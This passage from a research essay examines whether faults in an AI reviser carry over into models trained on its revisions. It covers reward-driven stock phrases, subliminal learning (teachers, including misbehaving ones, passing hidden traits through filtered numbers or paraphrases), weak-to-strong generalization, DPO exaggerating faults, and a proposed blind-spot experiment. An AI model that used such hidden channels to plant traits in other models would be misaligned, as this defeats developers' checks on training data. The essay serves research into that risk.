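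Stock phrases can spread in large models as well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality, in which answers that mentioned such creatures tended to earn higher rewards. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in those written with it.

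OpenAI then found many of these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which used them more than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The habit began with a reward rather than with revision, and OpenAI doesn't report how much the reused answers contributed. But a revision instruction, like the Nerdy prompt, shapes the text that developers train on, and the habits it encourages can remain after the instruction is gone.

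### Traits hidden in the wording

Models can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team prompted one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned another copy, the student, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to misbehave passed on misbehaviour in the same way.

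These experiments did not use critique and revision, but Gisler and colleagues came closer by having the teacher rewrite existing text. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and asked it to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, and a word filter removed references to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases.

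The student preferred dolphins 19.1 points and eagles 11.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from an unprompted teacher. The effects for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. When a teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased claims that dolphins are vicious, its student still preferred dolphins 18.1 points more often. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so small differences in meaning may have remained.

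Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. Telling a teacher model that it loves owls shifts its internal activations in a particular direction. This shift makes the teacher talk about owls and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model trained on those numbers can predict them better if it learns the same shift, which then affects its answers about animals too. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait.

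This also explains why the teacher and student usually need to come from the same model. Models represent concepts differently, so a shift that helps one predict the text may not help another. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when the two share an origin.

The effect may be fragile, however. According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

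W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices, their rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets the correction's size. In open models, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training.

The system prompt also mattered. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The untrained model named wolves in 8.9%. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the effect has been strongest, because the company doesn't disclose its method.

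For subliminal learning to affect critique and revision, the reviser and the starting model would probably have to share an origin, as they do whenever a model revises its own answers. The reviser would also need a trait that the starting model lacks. An exact copy has no such trait, but the revision instruction could create one by shifting the reviser's activations, much as the instruction to love owls does. The training method would also have to pick up the shift, and the trait would have to survive in text that the reviser mostly copied from the draft. A light edit gives the trait less chance to appear than a full paraphrase does.

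### When errors average out

Training can also remove some of the reviser's errors. Suppose the reviser wrongly cuts 30% of the safety warnings from the answers it revises. If it cuts them at random, most answers that need a warning still have one, and a model trained on them that always gives its most likely answer may include a warning nearly every time one is needed. If the reviser instead cuts every warning about medicines and no others, the model can learn that rule, and its answers about medicines will then lack warnings at any sampling temperature.

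Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much of a supervisor's error a student copies. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They then measured

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

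The students nearly always beat their supervisors. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. But when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of it. Of the tasks tested, this is the closest to judging tone and values, where critique and revision also has no outside test.

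The students did copy some errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, although larger students copied fewer mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels.

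These results only partly apply to revision. The students chose between labels or predicted a single chess move, so a student that leaned slightly towards the right answer got full credit. A model that samples whole answers and leans only slightly away from a fault will still show it some of the time. The students also knew much more than their supervisors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a simple model how a student can use its broader pretraining to learn what the teacher cannot capture. A model that learns from its own revisions has no such advantage, and its earlier training may favour the same fault.

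The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to what a student will inherit. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple linear student that learns from one supervisor:

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

The student filters out the supervisor's errors that it cannot represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The proof does not cover the fine-tuning of language models. If the principle carries over, it would do little to keep out stock phrases or a habit of hedging, since a language model can easily represent both.

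More data doesn't necessarily help with systematic errors. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study a teacher that relies on a misleading cue, such as recognising cows by the pasture behind them. If unusual backgrounds are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the images it labels for the student, the student will outperform the teacher given enough labels. Otherwise, the student's advantage shrinks as the mismatch grows and can disappear even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image benchmarks supported these theoretical results.

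### Learning the direction of a correction

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn the general direction of improvement from many imperfect revisions and go further than any of them. Whether it does depends on the training method.

The researchers first used a quality that software can count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings before training. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. When the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The preferred answers had fewer headings than the model already wrote, but they had more than the answers they were paired with, so training pushed the number up.

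General quality showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the better of two answers from weaker models lowered this to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

Ordinary fine-tuning on revisions is therefore unlikely to carry a model past the reviser, because it trains the model to match the revisions. DPO on drafts and revisions can, but the 81 headings show that it can also exaggerate a fault that the reviser adds. If each revision contains one more apology than its draft, DPO may teach the model to apologise constantly.

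### What the remedies cost and achieve

Using a reviser from a different model family should block most hidden traits, since these seem to depend on the models having a common origin. It helps less with faults left over from the draft, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. It can also cause more forgetting, as GPT-5.5's edits of clock readings did in the ReDraft experiments. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that generates the data for unwanted traits. This takes little effort but finds only the traits the developer thinks to test for.

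Filtering revisions with a verifier has the clearest measured benefit. In the Countdown experiment, leaving out the incorrect revisions raised accuracy by 10 points. But a verifier removes only the faults it checks for, and no verifier exists for most questions of tone or values.

When there is no outside test, developers can have a model discard revisions that don't improve on the draft. In the summary experiments by Scheurer and colleagues, choosing the best of five revisions raised the share that fixed the main fault by about 8 percentage points, but required generating five times as many revisions and judging them. Discarding all five when none fixed the fault would have removed more bad targets but left less training data. A judge that misses the same faults as the reviser would still approve revisions that contain them.

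People can check a random sample of the targets. If 1% of targets contain a fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but the reader still has to notice it. At the detection rates in the hidden-flaw test by Saunders and colleagues, a person working alone would need to read about 1,100 targets to have a 95% chance of catching a fault, or about 660 with the help of critiques. Even a reader who noticed every fault would not find hidden traits this way.

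Some human checking may be unavoidable. Li and Cai construct two cases in which a supervisor that helps the student in one harms it in the other. Because the supervisors' labels are the same in both, no procedure can tell the cases apart without some correct answers. Comparing several supervisors shows how their errors differ, but not the error they all share. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the number of correct answers needed to choose among supervisors depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student.

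Varying the principles takes almost no extra work and can make a fault the reviser adds less systematic. If one of 16 principles triggers a stock phrase and the reviser draws one principle at random per answer, about 6% of the targets will contain the phrase, too few for it to become the model's most likely ending. But random draws won't help if the reviser misreads all the principles the same way. The measured effects are mixed. Adding principles about harm did not raise harmlessness scores in Constitutional AI, while the broader constitution in *Beyond Preferences* was associated with far fewer harmful answers.

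Developers can also change the training loss. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's. For their largest student and smallest supervisor, this raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it did not help on every task. If a model shares a fault with its reviser, this kind of loss could make the model more confident in the fault.

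### Planting a known blind spot

A direct test would give a reviser a known blind spot and see whether the trained model ends up with the fault. The researchers would:

1. Choose a fault that software can count and that the starting model sometimes shows, such as leaving out a warning about mixing two medicines.
2. Prepare two copies of a reviser and train one of them to overlook this fault, while keeping their other skills as similar as possible.
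3. Have both copies revise the same drafts.
4. Train one copy of the starting model on each set of revisions.
5. Count the fault in both trained models' answers to new prompts.

They could then calculate

inheritance = (difference in fault rate between the trained models) / (difference in fault rate between the two sets of targets).

If 40% of one set of targets and 10% of the other contain the fault, and the models trained on them show it in 31% and 10% of their answers, inheritance is 0.7, the 21-point difference between the models divided by the 30-point difference between the targets. A value of 0 would mean that the fault averaged out, and a value above 1 that training amplified it. The researchers should measure inheritance both at temperature 1 and with the most likely answers, since the two results could differ widely.

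To test for hidden traits, researchers could remove every prompt for which either set of targets contains the fault, then train both models again on the rest. If the two models still differed, one must have learned the fault from the wording of revisions that appear sound. Repeating the test with a reviser from another model family would show whether it matters that the reviser and the trained model share an origin. The researchers should also ask the trained models to revise faulty drafts, because a model might inherit the reviser's failure to notice the fault as well as the fault itself.

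None of the studies described here ran this test. Gisler and colleagues came closest. They planted a trait in a model that rewrites text, trained another copy of the model on the rewritten text, and measured the trait. But the trait was a preference for an animal rather than a failure to notice something, and the rewriting model did not criticise or correct the text. Burns and colleagues tried different kinds of errors in their labels, and their first results suggest that models trained on those labels do better when the errors are harder to imitate. The partial editor in the experiments by Misra and colleagues left faults in at random, so it had no lasting blind spot.

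The test would not need unusual resources, since both the paraphrase experiment and the Llama replication used about 10,000 fine-tuning examples. It would be harder to run for errors of value. Software can count missing warnings, but people would have to agree on what counts as deception and then judge whether an answer encourages someone to deceive a relative.
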